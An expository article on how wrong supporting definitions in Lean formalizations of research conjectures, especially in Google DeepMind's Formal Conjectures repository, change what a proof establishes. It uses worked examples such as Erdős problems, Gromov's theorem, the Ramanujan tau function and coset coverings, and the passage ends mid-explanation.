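# Wrong supporting definitions in formally stated research conjectures

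## Formal conjectures and the definitions beneath them

A formal conjecture is an unsolved mathematical problem written in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step. Mathematicians write problems in this form so that the program can check whether a proposed proof is correct. The form suits AI systems, which can generate proofs faster than human referees can read them.

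Each formal conjecture has a theorem line that states the problem, and most rely on supporting definitions that fix what the words in that line mean. If a supporting definition is wrong, the theorem line can look correct but state a different problem from the one intended. The machine's check will still accept a correct proof of it.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura began the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual. A user writes definitions, states theorems about them and supplies proofs, usually with tactics, which are small programs that fill in proof steps.

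Almost everyone who formalizes a conjecture builds on existing definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already defines prime numbers, finite sets, polynomials and much else, and a Lean file that mentions prime numbers ordinarily uses Mathlib's definition. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reported that the library had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. Rothgang lists certified proofs as one benefit of formal mathematics for people reviewing papers, but warns, "You would still need to review the definitions!"

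The kernel is the small program at Lean's core that accepts or rejects a finished proof. Tactics or an AI system may find a proof by any means. Lean then translates the result into a minimal language, and the kernel checks it there. According to the online explainer *What is the kernel?*, the kernel is kept small so that anyone who trusts it can ignore possible bugs in the much larger software that searched for the proof. It is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check Lean's proofs independently.

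A conjecture has no proof yet, so its Lean file uses the word `sorry` in place of one. Lean accepts the statement and records the gap as an axiom named `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from earlier results. A finished proof should depend on at most three: `propext` (logically equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (anything nonempty has an element one can pick) and `Quot.sound` (related representatives become equal in a quotient). Solving an open problem in Lean means replacing its `sorry` with a proof that the kernel accepts and that uses no axioms beyond these three.

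All of this concerns whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean's manual separates from the question of what its statement means. The manual's recommended checks rely on somebody having already settled the meaning. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) states that "a clean proof of the wrong statement is not evidence for the intended theorem".

### A conjecture file, part by part

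Formal Conjectures is Google DeepMind's open repository of research problems in Lean. One of its files states the first problem in a catalogue of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4} qualifies because its eight subsets have the sums 0 through 7, each exactly once. The set {1, 2, 3} fails because its subsets {1, 2} and {3} have the same sum. The conjecture is that if such a set has n elements and lies inside {1, ..., N}, then N must be at least some fixed positive multiple of 2ⁿ.

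Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets and AI models, has a copy of the file. Shortened, and with a gloss after each double dash, its core looks like this:

```lean
/-- A is sum-distinct for N if A ⊆ {1, ..., N} and all subset sums differ. -/
abbrev IsSumDistinctSet (A : Finset ℕ) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=
  A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N ∧                               -- A lies in {1, ..., N}
  (fun (⟨S, _⟩ : A.powerset) => S.sum id).Injective  -- different subsets, different sums

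/-- If A is sum-distinct for N and has n elements, then N ≫ 2^n. -/
theorem erdos_1 :
  ∃ C > (0 : ℝ),                          -- there is a positive constant C such that
  ∀ (N : ℕ) (A : Finset ℕ)                -- for every N and every finite set A,
    (_ : IsSumDistinctSet A N), N ≠ 0 →   -- if A is sum-distinct for N and N is not 0,
    C * 2 ^ A.card < N := by sorry        -- then C times 2^|A| is less than N
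```

The sentences between `/--` and `-/` are English comments that describe what the code is supposed to mean. Lean never checks the code against them.

`IsSumDistinctSet` is the supporting definition, introduced with `abbrev`, one of Lean's keywords for definitions. It combines a condition on where the set lies with a condition on its sums. The theorem line, `erdos_1`, refers to sums only through this definition. It also includes the clause `N ≠ 0`. When N is 0, the empty set satisfies the definition and the inequality becomes C < 0, which no positive C satisfies. Without the clause, the conjecture would therefore be false for a reason unrelated to Erdős's question.

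The file later states that 4 is the least N for which a sum-distinct set can have three elements. This works as a test statement, a simple fact with a known answer that checks whether the definition behaves as intended. The file labels it "undergraduate", although the repository has a separate label for tests. Unlike the conjecture, it has a complete proof. The set {1, 2, 4} shows that N = 4 is enough, and N = 3 is too small because the only candidate is {1, 2, 3}, which fails since 1 + 2 = 3.

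### The definitions on which a statement depends

The meaning of `erdos_1` depends on definitions outside its theorem line. The line uses `IsSumDistinctSet`, the natural numbers, the real numbers, finite sets and their size. The definition of `IsSumDistinctSet` in turn uses intervals, the collection of all subsets of a set, sums and injective functions, which have definitions of their own. A statement depends on the definitions of every constant in its theorem line, every constant in those definitions, and so on until no new constants appear.

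*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the context of a formal statement F as all the declarations F depends on, directly or indirectly. Let Dep(x) be the set of declarations x refers to directly. Then C₀ = Dep(F), and Cₖ₊₁ is Cₖ together with Dep(d) for every d in Cₖ. The context is the union of all the Cₖ. In practice, the paper's extraction tool records the names and types of Mathlib declarations without following their dependencies, so it relies on the library's definitions being correct.

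The set includes the bodies of definitions but not proofs. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, explain why. Every theorem or definition in Lean has a type and a body. A theorem's type is its statement and its body is the proof, which the kernel has checked, so anything that appears only in the proof cannot change the statement. A definition's type gives much less information. The type of `IsSumDistinctSet` specifies only that it takes a finite set and a number and returns a proposition. Its mathematical content is all in the body, so a badly wrong version would have the same type.

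Leaving out the proofs can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. For a central theorem in a Lean development of Brownian motion, Yanahama and Sannai's tool cut 227 project declarations to 14. In a cryptography project made up largely of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. A short theorem statement can therefore still leave a reviewer with a lot to read. In an extreme case examined by Shen and colleagues, the full statement of the main result is `theorem main : MainStatement`. They found that 24 of the 4,550 declarations in the theorem's project files fix its meaning. The accompanying manuscript requires a two-dimensional object, but none of the 24 imposes that dimension. OpenAI, which published the project, had disclosed the omission in its notes. An AI reviewer with access to all the files still reported that the formal statement matched the informal claim.

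Some supporting definitions do not appear in the text of the theorem line. Lean fills in details that the writer leaves out, such as the kind of number that a symbol denotes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the repository, gives the example 1 / 2 * 2, where the slash refers to a different definition of division depending on the kind of number. The result is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, because Lean's natural-number division rounds down.

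The kernel works only from this set. Suppose the file on Problem 1 had left out the condition on sums, so that `IsSumDistinctSet` required only that A lie in {1, ..., N}. The theorem line would not change. But the full set {1, ..., N}, which has N elements, would now qualify, and the conjecture would require that C · 2ᴺ < N for every positive N. No positive C works, because 2ᴺ grows faster than N. A few lines of Lean would disprove `erdos_1`, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof, because the statement is false under the altered definition. The English comment above the theorem would still describe the original problem, which the disproof would not resolve.

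### The repository and the Erdős catalogue

Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures in May 2025, and it grew quickly. Firsching (2025), in *The Formal Conjectures repo*, reported 448 open conjectures and 334 solved problems, and noted that most statements needed few definitions beyond Mathlib. The repository contains 7,559 statements according to the later version of its paper. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems and 2,923 have a known solution on paper, though often not in Lean. The remaining 2,994 are supporting statements: tests, textbook facts and basic theory about new definitions.

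These figures count Lean statements, and one problem often has several because contributors add special cases and variants. Erdős problems account for 3,424 statements, 827 of them open. Another 1,800 come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and 879 from Wikipedia. The most common subjects are number theory and combinatorics.

When Mathlib lacks a concept, contributors write the definition themselves, and Google DeepMind asks them in its guide to add basic tests for it. More widely useful definitions go into a shared directory, which now has 251 files and covers Turing machines, densities of sets of numbers, and Ramsey numbers for hypergraphs, among other concepts. Sharing definitions saves work and keeps the conjectures consistent with one another, but one faulty definition can affect every conjecture that uses it.

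When a problem asks for a value, such as the smallest n with property P, the file contains a definition for the answer, with `sorry` as its body, and a theorem that refers to it. The solver fills in both the answer and the proof. The repository's README, also titled *Formal Conjectures*, points out that a solver asked which numbers have property P could reply "the set of numbers with property P" and prove it at once. The kernel cannot check whether an answer is informative, so a person has to judge that.

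The largest source of problems is the Erdős Problems site, erdosproblems.com. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems in early 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which ones had solutions and which ones people had forgotten (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the site's database held 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026. The database listed 576 as resolved and 318 as having a solution in Lean, and marked 11 as ambiguously worded.

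The site states problems in English, and the repository translates them into Lean. Other projects build on these translations, so an error in the repository can affect them too. For example, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test of AI systems on open problems, takes 50 of its 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures.

### Misformalization

A misformalization is a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. *Formal Conjectures* sorts these errors into three levels by how much the person who wrote the Lean code is at fault. At the translation level, the English source is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer gets it wrong. At the underspecified level, the source is accurate but leaves out details that an expert would supply. At the source level, the English text is not what its author intended. For someone who knows Lean well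 but not the mathematics, errors at each level are harder to repair than those at the level before.

Within the levels the paper distinguishes six types.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: Lean parses the text differently from what the writer expected | In Erdős Problem 1054, a misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it |
| Translation | Semantic: the writer overlooks how Lean represents a type or operation | A definition of "all coefficients are odd" included the endless zero coefficients above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial satisfied it |
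| Translation | Misrepresentation: the Lean text changes a quantifier, a connective or a hypothesis | Problem 944 asks whether suitable graphs exist, and the Lean version looked for them only on one given set of vertices |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention: the source relies on something experts take for granted | A problem on Ben Green's list tacitly concerns large N, and the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards |
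| Source | Reporting: the statement changes as authors repeat it | Problem 918 circulated with chromatic number "ℵ₀" where a 1968 paper has "at most ℵ₀" |
| Source | Mathematical: the original text contains a real mistake | Problem 728 lacked an upper bound, and without it the question is trivial |

Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations across the repository, and some of the fixes also improved the informal English statements. Problem 978, for example, originally asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values free of certain repeated factors. Several attempts to state it in Lean showed that the question needed extra hypotheses, which the informal version now includes.

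The classification groups faults by cause and does not record whether a fault is in the theorem line or in a supporting definition, a difference that matters a good deal to reviewers. Someone who knows Lean and compares Problem 1054 with its English comment has a fair chance of spotting the bracket fault, because it is in the theorem line. The fault about odd coefficients was in the definition `HasOddCoeffs`, and a theorem line that uses that name looks correct.

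## How a wrong definition changes what a proof establishes

The harm a wrong definition does depends on which objects it covers and where the theorem statement uses it. A definition is too narrow if it leaves out objects it should include, and too wide if it covers any it shouldn't. It can appear in a hypothesis, where it limits the cases a proof must cover, or in the goal, where it is part of what the proof must show.

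### Narrow and wide definitions

A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, which are the divisors smaller than the number. The first two are 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 and 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Two old conjectures are that every perfect number is even and that there are infinitely many perfect numbers. The table shows how two deliberately wrong definitions of "perfect" affect these conjectures.

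| Wrong definition | In a hypothesis: "every perfect number is even" | In the goal: "infinitely many numbers are perfect" |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: n must also be below 100 | Weaker. Only 6 and 28 remain, and both are even. If no number qualified, the statement would be vacuous. | Stronger, and refutable, because fewer than 100 numbers can qualify. |
| Too wide: the proper divisors need only add up to n or more | Stronger, and refutable, because 945 is odd and its proper divisors add up to 975. | Weaker, and provable in a few lines, because every positive multiple of 6 qualifies. |

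A result about the wrong statement can still be useful. If the formal statement is stronger than the intended one, a proof of it also proves the intended conjecture. Under the wide definition, for instance, a proof that every qualifying number is even would cover all the perfect numbers. The counterexample 945 does not disprove the original conjecture, because 945 is not perfect. If the formal statement is weaker, a disproof of it also disproves the intended conjecture, but a proof of it does not prove that conjecture. Unfortunately, a faulty definition tends to make the useless kind of result easy to obtain. Finding 945 or checking 6 and 28 requires no new mathematics, so an automated search is likely to find these answers first.

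Like a definition that is too wide, a missing hypothesis makes a theorem cover more cases. By the logic of the table, this makes the statement stronger, but Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of Lean problem sets, class missing hypotheses among the errors that leave a statement weaker and easier to prove. Their example is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only in 0 and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which makes the statement stronger. They call the hypothesis essential, but the stronger statement is also true. By the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts, the null space has a complement in any dimension, and that complement can serve as U.

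The word "not" reverses these effects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an early formalization in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, that needed to define N as the smallest period of a sequence. Its hypothesis was that no number N′ below N is a period. But every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so 0 always counts as a period, and no positive N satisfies the hypothesis. Because of the "not", counting this one extra number as a period made the whole problem vacuous.

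Some definitions give a number rather than determine which objects qualify, and that number can be wrong. An example comes from Firsching's thread *Discussion* (2025), a public conversation about Formal Conjectures on the Lean community's chat server. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had used Anthropic's model Claude to draft a Lean version of the Bateman–Horn conjecture, which predicts how often several polynomials take prime values at once. The formula divides by the product of the polynomials' degrees, but another mathematician, Will Sawin, noticed that the draft left this product out. The product is 1 when all the polynomials are linear, and the classical proved case concerns a single linear polynomial, so checking the draft against that case would not have revealed the error.

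The same draft also failed to exclude constant polynomials. The constant polynomial 7 is prime at every n, far more often than the formula predicts, so the statement could be refuted. Kontorovich joked that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proof-finding system, could now solve the problem by disproving it.

### A definition that no polynomial satisfies

The faulty version of `HasOddCoeffs` was as narrow as a definition can be. *Formal Conjectures* gives its condition before and after the correction:

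```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  -- before: the coefficient is odd for every natural number i
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
  -- after: the coefficient is odd for every i up to the degree
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

As usually written, x² − x − 1 has three coefficients, all odd. In Mathlib, every polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i. For x² − x − 1, starting from the constant term, these are −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Zero is even, so the polynomial fails the old condition at i = 3. Every other polynomial also fails it at the first i above its degree.

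A real theorem about such polynomials shows the consequences of a wrong definition. The Mahler measure of a polynomial is the absolute value of its leading coefficient times the absolute values of all its roots outside the unit circle. A polynomial is reciprocal if reversing the order of its coefficients leaves them unchanged, up to an overall sign. *The Mahler Measure of Polynomials with Odd Coefficients* (Borwein, Hare and Mossinghoff, 2004) proves that the smallest Mahler measure of a nonreciprocal polynomial whose coefficients are all odd integers is the golden ratio φ, about 1.618. The polynomial x² − x − 1 attains it, because its roots are φ and −1/φ.

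This theorem combines two claims: every such polynomial has measure at least φ, and there is such a polynomial with measure exactly φ.

With the old `HasOddCoeffs`, the "every" claim is vacuous because no polynomial satisfies the definition. The definition requires the coefficient just above the degree to be odd, but that coefficient is 0. In Lean, any conclusion follows from this contradiction. The argument does not use the Mahler measure, so it would also prove that every such polynomial has measure at least 1,000,000 and that every such polynomial has measure below 1.

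The same contradiction refutes the "there is" claim. On paper, x² − x − 1 proves the claim, but the Lean definition excludes that polynomial. Formalizing only the lower bound would therefore give a trivial theorem, and formalizing the full result about the minimum would give a false statement, even though the theorem line would read correctly in both files.

The corrected condition checks coefficients only up to `natDegree`, Mathlib's degree as a natural number. The zero polynomial has no degree in the usual sense, but Mathlib sets its `natDegree` to 0. Its coefficient at i = 0 is 0, which is even, so the new definition excludes the zero polynomial.

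### Polynomial growth at radius 0

`HasOddCoeffs` was wrong at infinitely many values of i. `HasPolynomialGrowth`, another definition in the repository, was wrong at only one value, but that error did about as much damage.

The definition concerns groups, which are collections of elements that one can combine and invert, such as the integers under addition. A group is finitely generated if combining and inverting the elements of some finite list, called generators, produces all the others. Gromov (1981), in *Groups of Polynomial Growth and Expanding Maps*, defines the length of an element as the smallest number of generators and their inverses needed to write it. The identity, which is 0 for the integers, has length 0.

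The growth function counts the elements of length at most n. For the integers with the generator 1, these are the numbers from −n to n, so the count is 2n + 1. For pairs of integers, it is 2n² + 2n + 1. For the free group on two generators, where a generator cancels only with its own inverse, it is 2·3ⁿ − 1. A group has polynomial growth if there are constants C and d such that the count is at most C·nᵈ for every n ≥ 1. The integers and the pairs of integers have polynomial growth, but the free group does not.

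Gromov's theorem is that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth if and only if it is virtually nilpotent. Nilpotent groups include all commutative groups and some that are close to commutative. A virtually nilpotent group contains a nilpotent subgroup of finite index, so finitely many shifted copies of it cover the whole group. Joseph Wolf proved in 1968 that virtually nilpotent groups have polynomial growth. Gromov proved the much harder converse in 1981.

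The Lean definition originally required the bound C·nᵈ at every natural number n. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0. According to Google DeepMind's *Gromov's theorem on groups of polynomial growth*, the documentation of the Lean file, the repository's growth function counts the elements that words of length at most n can reach. At n = 0 the only such word is the empty one, which gives the identity, so the count is 1. The bound at n = 0 is therefore 1 ≤ C·0ᵈ, and there are two cases:

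- If d is 1 or more, then 0ᵈ = 0 and the bound becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false.
- If d is 0, then 0⁰ = 1 in Lean, and the bound holds at n = 0 for any C of at least 1. But n⁰ = 1 for every other n as well, so the growth function must never exceed C.

If d = 0, the group must be finite. Suppose it had more than C elements. Choose a finite set of more than C elements, and let L be the greatest length among them. The growth function at L counts all of these elements, so it exceeds C, which contradicts the bound. Conversely, every finite group satisfies the definition with d = 0 and C equal to its number of elements. `HasPolynomialGrowth` was therefore equivalent to finiteness.

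This changed both directions of Gromov's theorem. The direction that Gromov proved became trivial. Only finite groups now had "polynomial growth", and every finite group is virtually nilpotent, because the subgroup containing only the identity is nilpotent and has finite index. Proving the Lean version therefore did not require Gromov's argument, which takes a limit of the group as seen from farther and farther away and relies on deep results about continuous groups of symmetries.

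Wolf's direction became false, and the integers refute it. They are commutative, hence virtually nilpotent, but they are infinite.

An "if and only if" statement can expose a wrong definition. If P and Q are equivalent, any version of P that differs from it for even one group is not equivalent to Q. The full theorem with the faulty definition was therefore false, and disproving it could reveal the error. If the file had stated only Gromov's direction, the theorem would have had a famous name and been true, but nearly empty.

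The repaired definition requires the bound only for n > 0. The integers then satisfy it with C = 3 and d = 1, since 2n + 1 ≤ 3n for every positive n. Writing the bound as C·(n + 1)ᵈ would also have worked. Google DeepMind's file now has a lemma that no infinite group satisfies the old condition, with a comment that under that condition an infinite, finitely generated nilpotent group would be a counterexample to Gromov's theorem.

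By May 2026 the definition had moved to a shared file, Google DeepMind's *FormalConjecturesForMathlib.Algebra.Group.GrowthFunction*, where other conjectures can use it. The same file defines superpolynomial growth by how the growth function behaves "eventually", so small values of n do not affect that definition.

### The same theorem with a hypothesis missing

Another Lean version of Gromov's theorem had a correct definition but a faulty theorem statement. When Kontorovich proposed adding the theorem to Formal Conjectures, Yaël Dillies replied in Firsching's thread that LeanCamCombi, a separate Lean library, already had it. The statement there was `HasPolynomialGrowth G ↔ IsVirtuallyNilpotent G`, and Kontorovich could not find the assumption that G is finitely generated.

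The library's definition of polynomial growth included a finite generating set, but this helps only in the direction that assumes polynomial growth. A virtually nilpotent group need not have a finite generating set.

Kontorovich's counterexample was the infinite direct sum of copies of ℤ/2. Its elements are infinite strings of 0s and 1s with only finitely many 1s, added position by position with 1 + 1 = 0. The group is commutative, so it is virtually nilpotent. But it has no finite generating set, because any finite list of strings has a last position where a 1 occurs, and no combination of them has a 1 beyond it. It therefore cannot have polynomial growth.

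Dillies had followed lecture notes that stated the theorem without the assumption. Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out that the notes introduce a finite generating set a few lines earlier, and Dillies corrected the library.

This fault left Gromov's direction intact, while the fault at n = 0 removed its content. The missing hypothesis was also easier to find, because a reader who compares the LeanCamCombi theorem line with a textbook statement can notice that "finitely generated" is absent. The same comparison would not expose the fault in `HasPolynomialGrowth`, because mathematicians commonly write the bound as C·nᵈ without excluding n = 0, and the Lean definition closely copied this. On paper nobody checks radius 0, since growth is about large n, but a Lean definition with "for all n" includes it.

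### Default values

A function in Lean returns a value for every input of the right type. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but Lean's division must return something, and Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. Users can therefore write x / y without first proving that y is not 0, and theorems that need this condition include it as a hypothesis. The convention creates no contradiction, because Mathlib proves that (x / y) · y = x only when y ≠ 0, but it can change the meaning of a definition.

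Ammanamanchi and colleagues list division by zero, square roots of negative numbers and subtraction of natural numbers among the operations that cause trouble in Lean problem sets. Mathlib's documentation, *Infinite sum and product over a topological monoid*, gives the default values for sums and products that do not converge. Suprema and infima also have defaults. Each condition in the last column looks harmless but goes wrong.

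| Expression | Value in Lean | Condition that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | "1/x < 0.01", meant to select large positive numbers, also includes x = 0 |
| 2 − 3 in the natural numbers | 0 | "a − b ≤ 1", meant to select numbers close together, includes a = 2 and b = 100 |
| √(−1) in the real numbers | 0 | "√x < 1", meant for x from 0 up to 1, includes every negative x |
| 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ in the real numbers | 0 | "the reciprocals of A add up to less than 1" includes the set of all positive integers |
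| 2 · 2 · 2 ⋯ in the real numbers | 1 | "the product of the terms is at most 1" includes the sequence 2, 2, 2, … |
| Supremum of {0, 1, 2, …} in the real numbers | 0 | "the supremum of A is at most 10" includes this unbounded set |
| Infimum of the empty set of natural numbers | 0 | "the least n with property P" is 0 when no n has the property |

The same default can make one definition too wide and another too narrow. For example, the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ wrongly satisfies the condition "the sum is less than 1" and wrongly fails "the sum is greater than 1".

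A default value can also make a hypothesis impossible to satisfy. Erdős conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set of positive integers have an infinite sum, the set contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. A careless formalizer might express "infinite sum" as "for every real number C, the sum is greater than C". In Lean, a real-valued sum is always a real number, so it cannot exceed every real number. No set would satisfy the hypothesis, and the formal conjecture would be vacuously true. The formalizer can fix this by stating directly that the series does not converge, or by taking the sum in `ENNReal`, Mathlib's type of nonnegative real numbers with ∞ added, where this series has the value ∞.

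Erdős Problem 1054, the one with the misplaced bracket, shows how easily an undefined value can arise. There, f(n) is the least number m whose divisors, added one at a time in increasing order, reach a running total of exactly n. No such m exists for n = 2, because the smallest divisor is 1 and the two smallest add up to at least 3. A Lean definition that used the infimum would set f(2) to 0. That single value would not affect the problem's question about the limit superior of f(n)/n, but it would make it false that f(n) is at least 1 for every n.

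`Set.ncard`, Mathlib's count of a set as a natural number, also has a default value, returning 0 for an infinite set. Suppose a definition of polynomial growth used this count without requiring a finite generating set. One could then choose every element of an infinite group as a generator. Every element would have length at most 1, so the count of elements of length at most n would be 0 for every positive n, and every infinite group would satisfy the definition. The repository's definition avoids this by requiring a finite generating set.

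Lean's definition of convergence can also surprise a mathematician. By default, Mathlib requires a sum to approach the same limit regardless of the order of its terms. In calculus, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ⋯ has the sum log 2, but rearranging its terms can change the sum. It therefore has no sum in Mathlib's stricter sense, and Lean's ordinary infinite-sum notation gives it the value 0. For products, Mathlib's definition can be more permissive than others. The infinite product of 1/2 with itself converges to 0 in Mathlib, although some authors would say that it diverges. The product 0 · 1 · 2 · 3 ⋯ also converges to 0 in Mathlib, because its first factor is 0.

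### What a default would do to the Ramanujan tau function

The repository's definition of the Ramanujan tau function relies on an infinite product. The values τ(1), τ(2), τ(3) and so on are the coefficients in

X · (1 − X)²⁴ · (1 − X²)²⁴ · (1 − X³)²⁴ ⋯ = τ(1)X + τ(2)X² + τ(3)X³ + ⋯

The online encyclopedia MathWorld gives the first five values of τ as 1, −24, 252, −1472 and 4830. Google DeepMind's *Ramanujan τ-function* names the left-hand side Δ and defines it, apart from some namespace labels, as `X * ∏' (n : ℕ+), (1 - X ^ n) ^ 24`, where `∏'` is Mathlib's infinite product.

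Two statements in the file use τ. The Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture is that |τ(p)| ≤ 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974, according to LMFDB, an online database of number theory. Lehmer's conjecture is that τ(n) is never 0 for positive n.

If the product had not converged in Lean's sense, Lean would have given it the value 1. Then Δ would be X, τ(1) would be 1, and every other τ(n) would be 0. Both theorem statements would read exactly the same, but the Ramanujan–Petersson bound, which Deligne proved, would reduce to 0 ≤ 2p^(11/2) and take only a few lines of Lean to prove. Lehmer's conjecture, as formalized, would be false at n = 2.

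Some true facts about τ also hold for the collapsed function. Ramanujan observed that τ(mn) = τ(m)τ(n) whenever m and n have no common factor, and Kontorovich suggested adding this to the file. The collapsed function also has this property, because both sides are 0 unless m and n are both 1. Proving it as a test would therefore not have revealed the problem, whereas trying to prove τ(2) = −24 would have. In June 2025 the file included τ(2) = −24, but with `sorry` in place of a proof.

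A lemma that the product converges was also unproved at the time, but it is true. Convergence here means that each coefficient converges. The factor (1 − Xⁿ)²⁴ begins 1 − 24Xⁿ, so multiplying by it does not change the coefficient of any power of X below n. Each coefficient of the product therefore stops changing after finitely many factors.

General criteria for this kind of convergence are easy to get wrong, even for experts. In Firsching's thread, the Lean contributor Bhavik Mehta guessed that, apart from a condition on the constant terms, the product converges if each coefficient of the factors tends to 0. Antoine Chambert-Loir replied with the counterexample with factors 1 − X/n. The coefficient of X in their product is −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯), which diverges. With ordinary real coefficients, Lean would assign that product the value 1.

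The convergence that τ needs now follows from a theorem in Mathlib. By April 2026, Mathlib's *Product topology on power series* included the result that a product of factors 1 + fᵢ converges if the order of fᵢ, the lowest power of X that appears in it, tends to infinity. For τ, the order of the n-th term is n. The repository's own lemma would therefore have a short proof, but the lemma does not appear in Google DeepMind's May 2026 documentation of the file, which lists the definitions of Δ and τ and the two conjectures.

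A finite product would have avoided the question. Since factors from (1 − Xⁿ)²⁴ onwards cannot affect τ(n), one can define τ(n) as the coefficient of Xⁿ in X · (1 − X)²⁴ ⋯ (1 − Xⁿ⁻¹)²⁴. Kontorovich got this suggestion from Google's model Gemini, and Junyan Xu had proposed it earlier for the repository. Other contributors preferred the infinite product because it is closer to the usual mathematical statement and so easier to recognise, although it requires a convergence proof. The finite version can also be defined wrongly. In the thread, Kontorovich wrote the product as running over all i < n, and a standard Lean range of that kind starts at i = 0. The factor for i = 0 is (1 − X⁰)²⁴ = 0, which would make τ(n) equal to 0 for every positive n.

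## Definitions that carry the right name and state another concept

A definition can handle every edge case correctly and still describe the wrong object. The definitions in this section needed a different concept, whereas the repair to `HasPolynomialGrowth` changed only one value of n. The mismatch arose either because a word in the Lean file has a different technical meaning from the one the problem's author intended, or because mathematicians use the word in several ways.

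### A partition that does not fill the group

Erdős Problem 274 asks whether any group has an exact covering by two or more cosets whose sizes are all different. If H is a subgroup of a group G, combining one fixed element of G with every element of H gives a coset of H. Cosets form an exact covering if every element of the group lies in exactly one of them. For example, in ℤ/6, the numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, the subgroup {0, 2, 4} has two cosets, {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. These form an exact covering, but both have three elements, so they don't meet the problem's size condition.

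ℤ/6 cannot be partitioned into two or more cosets, all of different sizes. Its cosets have 1, 2, 3 or 6 elements, so the sizes would have to be 1, 2 and 3. A coset of size 3 contains all the even numbers or all the odd ones. A coset of size 2 is {0, 3}, {1, 4} or {2, 5}, which each contain one even and one odd number, so it overlaps every coset of size 3.

An early Lean version of the problem, in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 274*, used Mathlib's `Partition`. This definition applies to any system of objects in which every family has a join, the smallest object containing all its members. The definition's three conditions mean different things for subsets and for subgroups.

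| Condition in `Partition` | If the parts are subsets of G | If the parts are subgroups of G |
|---|---|---|
| No part is the smallest object | No part is empty | No part is {identity} |
| Each part meets the join of the others only in the smallest object | The parts do not overlap | Each part shares only the identity with the subgroup that the others generate |
| The join of all the parts is everything | The parts fill G | The parts generate G |

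For subsets this is the ordinary notion of a partition, but the Lean file applied it to subgroups. In ℤ/6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} share only 0, and they generate the group because 3 − 2 = 1. They therefore form a `Partition`, although their union {0, 2, 3, 4} has only 4 of the 6 elements. The theorem line also required every part to be a coset, which had no effect because every subgroup is a coset of itself. The two subgroups have different sizes, 2 and 3, so under the file's definitions ℤ/6 had the kind of covering that the problem asks for.

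The definition wrongly included this pair of subgroups and excluded every real exact covering by more than one coset. The cosets in such a covering do not overlap, so only one of them can contain the identity, and the others are not subgroups. The only example the two concepts share is the whole group taken as a single part.

Two other statements in the file relied on the same `Partition`. One was the Herzog–Schönheim conjecture, which covers infinite groups too. The index of a subgroup is the number of its cosets, and the conjecture is that if a group is split into two or more cosets, but finitely many, at least two of the subgroups have the same index. Leo Margolis and Ofir Schnabel proved this in 2019 for every group with fewer than 1,440 elements. The Lean version was false for ℤ/6, which has only six, because the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different indices, 3 and 2. The other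 statement covered only finite commutative groups, where the conjecture is a theorem. *The Herzog-Schönheim Conjecture for Covers of Groups* proves it for a class of subgroups that includes every subgroup of a commutative group. The Lean version of this theorem was also false for ℤ/6, which is commutative.

The replacement is a new definition made for the problem. *Formal Conjectures* gives it as follows, here with added glosses:

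```lean
structure Group.ExactCovering (G : Type*) [Group G]
    (ι : Type*) [Fintype ι] where       -- ι is a finite set of labels
  parts : ι → Subgroup G                -- a subgroup for each label
  reps : ι → G                          -- an element that shifts it to a coset
  nonempty (i : ι) : (parts i : Set G).Nonempty
  disjoint : (Set.univ (α := ι)).PairwiseDisjoint   -- no two cosets overlap
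    fun (i : ι) ↦ reps i • (parts i : Set G)
  covers : ⋃ i, reps i • (parts i : Set G) = Set.univ   -- their union is G
```

The symbol `⋃` is the union of sets, so `covers` now requires the cosets to fill the group. The structure stores a subgroup and a shifting element separately, so a coset need not be a subgroup. No shifts of {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} work, because two cosets with 2 and 3 elements cannot cover a group of 6. According to a comment above the structure, the contributors did not apply `Partition` to subsets of G because the related conjecture needs an index, and subsets have none. The `nonempty` condition is redundant, since a subgroup contains the identity.

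The old theorem line had a separate fault in a quantifier. At the time, a yes-or-no question in the repository ended in `↔ answer(sorry)`, and the solver replaced the `sorry` with True or False. In outline, the line changed like this:

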